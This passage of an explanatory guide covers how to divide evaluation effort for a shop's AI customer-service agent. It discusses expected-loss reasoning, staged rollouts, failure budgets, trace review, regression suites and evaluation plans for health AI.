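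A rollout also needs a way to turn its results into a decision. Google lists three requirements: a way to send the change to only some users, a process for judging whether the change is good or bad, and a link between that judgement and the release. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that releasing this way can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Even if the estimate is right, other methods have to deal with the remaining three quarters.

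### Where expected loss stops being a good guide

The rule is most useful when the answer survives bad guesses. The check for double refunds is worth its $200 as long as the chance that the fault is present exceeds 1.3%, so the shop hardly needs to argue about whether the right figure is 10% or 30%. The value of the leak test, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the guesses:

| Chance that the fault is present | $10,000 per leak | $50,000 per leak | $1 million per leak |
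|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $81 | $405 | $8,100 |
| 10% | $810 | $4,050 | $81,000 |
| 30% | $2,430 | $12,150 | $243,000 |

The test costs $3,000, so it is a waste of money in four of these nine cases and a bargain in several others. Nobody at the shop knows which case is the real one. Most leaks might reveal only what someone bought, while one in a thousand might reveal a customer's address to a violent former partner.

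Wagner says these quantities are hard to measure, and suggests using past projects to estimate them for types of fault instead of individual faults. Wagner also studied which inputs most affected the return from testing. In the detailed model, the kind of document that contained the fault had a large effect, and hourly labour costs had little. But that analysis left out the damage done by failures, for lack of data, and this is the most important number for the leak.

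Even with better estimates, an average can hide an unacceptable result. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, using models that work out a person's position in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. One design, trained many times, easily passed a test based on its average result, but at the fifth percentile it scored less than a tenth as well as guessing. They therefore base the decision to release on the fifth percentile. Someone lost in a mine relies on one phone with one trained model, which may perform far worse than the average.

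Expected loss also counts a dollar lost by the shop the same as a dollar lost by a customer who never agreed to the risk. It is reliable only while the failure rate is stable, so the estimate of one leak a month no longer holds once an attacker finds a way in.

Courts have faced a similar problem in negligence cases. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident and the gravity of the injury. In a 1966 case about a fire in Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council in London held that a reasonable person would guard against even a very small chance of harm if the harm was serious enough. A team can combine the two approaches. It can require tests for any failure that involves grave harm and meets one of the five conditions for testing before launch, then use expected loss to divide the rest of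 the budget.

For a grave failure, the team should also consider whether to buy a safeguard instead of a test. Suppose the shop could spend $1,000 to make the order system return only the records of the customer whose identity it had confirmed, and this would prevent 95% of leaks. By the same calculation, that safeguard would be worth $12,825. Testers could then focus on attacking the identity check, which is a much smaller target than everything the agent might say.

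Expected loss can still help a team choose how widely to release a system even if nobody can reliably price the harm, because the same unknown price applies to every option. A release to 5% of customers risks about a twentieth of the daily loss of a full release, whatever a leak costs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this reasoning to cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI models. It separates the harm a model adds from the harm attackers would do anyway, then compares release options by how much each reduces exposure. On its figures for June 2026, public API access was above the proposed limit on harm, and only internal use was clearly below it. The paper describes its inputs as assumptions that need replacing with historical data and audits, and it treats the structure of the calculation as more important than the dollar amounts.

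### A plan for the shop's agent

Suppose the shop has 400 staff hours for evaluation over about eight months. It could reasonably divide them like this:

| Stage | Main work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before traffic exists | Read synthetic traces, write code checks for firm rules, decide what to record | 60 |
| Before launch | Attack the routes to money and personal data, assemble a regression set | 120 |
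| Rollout | Read real traces, compare every refund with the returned items | 50 |
| Steady use | Review traces, repair faults, build judges for faults that persist | 120 |
| After a model change | Compare candidates, repeat the severe tests, read new traces | 50 |

This puts 45% of the effort before launch, mostly because the agent can pay out money and see addresses. If the agent only answered questions about products, the shop could move most of those 120 hours to later stages.

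#### Before traffic exists

Faults caused by missing instructions are the easiest to fix. The shop begins with error analysis on about 100 synthetic traces, fixes the obvious faults, and builds automated tests only for failures that remain. It also writes code checks for rules it already knows, such as the refund limit. For teams with less time, hamel.dev describes a minimum of 30 minutes spent reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change.

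At this stage the shop should also decide how much failure it will tolerate. Bajaj proposes giving each use of AI a failure budget according to its risk, and wants the company to do so before it picks a model, because the decision is a business and legal one. Each failure counts for more if it is severe. The share of the budget used is:

share used = (weighted failures per 1,000 requests ÷ budget) × 100%

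Suppose the shop allows one failure point per 1,000 conversations, or 90 points in a 30-day month. If a muddled answer counts as one point and a leaked address as 100, a single leak exceeds the month's budget. The weights are essential because a failure rate alone doesn't show how serious the failures are. For high-risk uses, Bajaj aims to keep undetected failures to 0.1%, which at the shop would be three a day, a good result if they were muddled answers but a disaster if they were leaks.

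The shop also has to decide before launch what to record, including a count of every refund the agent handles. Lin and colleagues point out that what a team logs affects what evidence it will have later.

#### Before launch

Most of the remaining work before launch goes into the few failures that the shop must find before customers do. Testers try to get customers' addresses and fraudulent refunds out of the system, and engineers turn each successful attempt into a repeatable test. A larger set of ordinary cases, such as a simple return or a question about delivery, shows whether the fixes have broken anything else.

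Before it sees any results, the shop should write down which ones would stop the release. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad score close to launch. hamel.dev suggests reporting two pass rates, one for checks that should block a release and one for problems the team can tolerate. This is safer than a single average, in which 50 polite answers could make up for a refund to the wrong person.

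A judge of tone would need 100 to 200 labels. The shop can wait to build one until it has real conversations, because it can then reuse the labels from its first reviews.

#### During the rollout

If the team chooses at random who receives the agent, a rollout can measure the agent's effect as well as expose its faults. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda first audited the tool's safety, then gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, Penda ran the tool but hid its warnings, so it could compare what the two groups did in situations that triggered a warning.

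Half is a large share for a first release in medicine. Penda accepted it because clinicians made every final decision and staff quickly reviewed any case in which a patient was harmed. They found no harm directly caused by the model's recommendations. The shop's agent deals with customers directly, so the shop has reason to start with a smaller share, or to keep human approval for refunds while more customers use the agent for questions.

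At the end of the two weeks, staff read about 100 of the 2,100 conversations, including some chosen at random. If 5% of conversations had wordy answers, staff would have a 79% chance of finding at least one in the first 30 they read, so that failure needed no separate test.

#### In steady use

For a system in production, hamel.dev recommends reviewing at least 100 new traces, typically every two to four weeks, and another 10 to 20 each week. The weekly batch focuses on outliers such as very long conversations or repeated attempts at the same task. A new system may need a full review every week until its failures settle into a pattern, while a mature one may need one only every month. An incident or a sudden rise in complaints warrants an immediate review. Anthropic also advises teams to sample transcripts weekly and sort through user feedback continuously.

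At the shop, full reviews every two to four weeks would cover 1,300 to 2,600 of about 1.1 million conversations a year. At three minutes per conversation, the reviews would take 65 to 130 hours a year. That workload is manageable, but more than 99% of conversations would go unread.

The team should record both the rate of each failure and the total harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that a system can become safer per use but do more harm overall, because the number of uses grows faster than the rate falls. If the shop halves its rate of wrong refunds while its traffic triples, it will make 50% more wrong refunds. L depends on the total, so a growing business should recalculate which tests are worth their cost. The paper also warns that people may not report harms that are private or spread thinly across many users, so a company needs surveys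 or usage data to find them.

Each confirmed failure adds a case to the regression set, which often grows to 100 examples or more. Anthropic describes how tests of new abilities can move into this set once the agent passes them reliably. A team then has two suites, one for quality and one for regressions. Descript regularly runs both on its video-editing agent. A quality suite with a perfect score can no longer guide improvements. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

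Without some way to remove tests, this process makes the suite slower and more expensive every month. hamel.dev bases the schedule on what a test costs, whether it still fails, and how much harm it could prevent. Applied to the shop, that might give:

| Test | Recent results | Harm if the fault returns | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check that refunds match returned items | All pass | High | After every change |
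| LLM judge of the new policy on sale items | None pass | Medium | After every attempt to fix it |
| LLM judge of handovers to staff | Some fail | Medium | Every night |
| Expensive LLM judge of politeness | All pass | Low | Retire it |
| Attempts to obtain another customer's address | All pass | Very high | Before every release, with harder attacks |

The expected-loss rule can also help a team decide when to retire a test. Suppose a judge costs $60 a run and has passed 26 times in a row. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the chance of a failure on the next run is plausibly no higher than about 11%. If the fault would cost $300 before someone noticed it in use, the next run is worth at most $33, which is less than it costs, so the shop should run the judge less often. If the fault would cost $135,000, the run would be worth $60 even if the chance of a failure were one in 2,000.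 Before retiring a test, the team should try making it harder, as hamel.dev advises, because the agent may have become good enough to pass the existing cases without having solved the problem.

Microsoft researchers tried a similar rule on a very large scale. Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, used past results to compare the cost of running each test with the cost of skipping it:

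- Running a test costs machine time, plus the chance of a false alarm multiplied by $9.60, the average cost of investigating one.
- Skipping it costs the chance that it would have found a defect, multiplied by $4.20 for each affected engineer and each hour of delay.

In a replay of more than 37 million past test runs from Windows, Office and Dynamics, the rule would have skipped 35% to just over 50% of the runs, depending on the product. In Windows, 0.2% of defects would have been missed by at least one stage of testing, but later tests would have caught all of them before they reached the main version of the code. The share was higher for Office (8.7%) and Dynamics (13.4%), though the estimated savings still exceeded the cost of finding those defects late.

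The saving was safe because every test still had to run at least once on each change before release. Without that requirement the method would be dangerous. It ignores severity and assigns no value to a test that has never found a defect, so a test for leaked addresses would be among the first it dropped. The results also come from simulations of conventional software, whose tests are more repeatable than a language model's. They support running tests less often between releases, but not deleting tests that guard against rare disasters.

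#### After a model change

When the shop switches to a new model, a long record of passes becomes weaker evidence, because it partly reflects the old model. The shop should raise its estimate of q for most faults, run the full regression set, and bring back any retired tests that are cheap to run. It can also replay old conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, then repeat the small rollout. hamel.dev advises against switching just in the hope of a general improvement. Error analysis should first suggest that the model is the problem, since a better model won't supply a tracking link that the agent has no way to fetch.

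Comparing many candidates can use up the budget before the team has tested any of them well. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends successive halving, in which a team tries every candidate on a few tasks, drops the weaker half, and spends more on the rest. If the shop ran eight models on 400 cases each, it would need 3,200 runs. With successive halving, it could run all eight on 25 cases, the best four on 50 more, and the best two on another 100, for a total of 600 runs.

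On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, successive halving met the paper's target for choosing an agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. The paper also examined agents that offered higher accuracy at a higher price. In 27 of 35 steps from one such agent to the next, there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the more expensive one was really better. So if two models tie on the shop's ordinary cases, the shop can take the cheaper one to the next stage. But 25 cases are far too few to reveal a rare leak, so the chosen model still has to go through the severe tests before any customer uses it.

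### How a plan for health AI differs

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work at Google, set out a plan for evaluating products that could injure people. They divide a system's life into developing the base model, developing a product that uses it, and monitoring after release. In every phase they combine multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge, LLM judges and expert reviews, and they assess accuracy, safety and usefulness separately. An answer can be accurate but unsafe, for instance if it gives precise details that help someone harm themselves.

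One way to decide what to test is to start from "critical user journeys", which describe a kind of user, what that person wants, and the steps they take. When someone types symptoms into a medical AI system, the main danger is that it misses a sign that the person needs urgent care. An alarmist answer can also do harm, so the tests have to cover both. When a clinician asks for a summary of a patient's notes, the main concern is an invented or missing fact.

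This approach falls between imagining every possible failure and waiting for real ones. Before the system has any users, a team can learn the journeys by watching how people seek care, then use each journey to identify a few failures that matter. The shop could do the same by following a return from the first message to the payment.

The health plan includes much more work before release than the shop needs. A product goes through expert review and red teaming, then often a trial in which nobody sees its output, a clinical pilot or a staged rollout. At each step, clinicians and developers agree on a passing score that fits the product's clinical risk. After release, the developer watches for changes in the system's behaviour, while the hospital or clinic checks whether it is safe in daily work. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely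 to be enough.

Expert labels are also harder to obtain in medicine. Two physicians who rate the same answers commonly differ by 30–40% or more. hamel.dev recommends that most small and medium-sized companies let a single expert decide what counts as good. This saves time and works well for questions such as whether a handover was clear. In medicine, one expert's labels could make an answer that doctors dispute look settled, and the LLM judge would repeat the error. A health team therefore needs several experts for difficult cases, which raises the cost of each judge well above the shop's $2,000.

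The plan doesn't set a budget or schedule for each phase, and the paper doesn't test whether teams that follow it release safer products. The plan is good evidence of what a large developer considers sensible when failures can injure people. A hospital with a fixed budget would still have to decide how many experts to take off their wards to label answers.

### Signs of a bad split

A quality suite that never fails is either too easy or aimed at the wrong things. If no test result in the past six months has changed a decision, whether by delaying a release, prompting a repair or settling an argument about a design, the team should move hours from running tests to reading traces. Likewise, a staged rollout merely delays the launch if the team widens every release on schedule and has never written down what would stop it.

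Incidents show the opposite problem, and the team can learn more from them if it records whether a matching test existed:

- If there was no test, the team compares the actual loss with what a test would have cost. An incident of wordy answers was a fair price to pay. Ten thousand dollars in double refunds was not.
- If a test existed but the team hadn't run it, the schedule is wrong, or the suite has become too slow to use.
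- If the test passed, d was lower than the team thought, and someone should check both the cases and the grader.
- If the test failed and the team released anyway, more tests won't help.

If a team first learns of most failures from customer complaints, it is probably reading too few traces. If a failure returns after it was fixed, the team has neglected its regression set. Having many LLM judges is suspicious if nobody can link each one to a failure in a trace, a firm rule or a serious harm. A team that spends nearly all its time maintaining judges has too little left to read traces.

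The shop can also check its guesses about q. Before launch, it lists the failures it has imagined and the chance that the agent has each one. If it gives 20 failures a 20% chance each, about four should turn up in tests or in use. If none has turned up after six months of careful reviews, the shop is probably imagining too many failures that the agent doesn't have, and can write fewer tests for the next product. If 12 turn up, its staff predict failures better than they thought and should test for more of them before launch.
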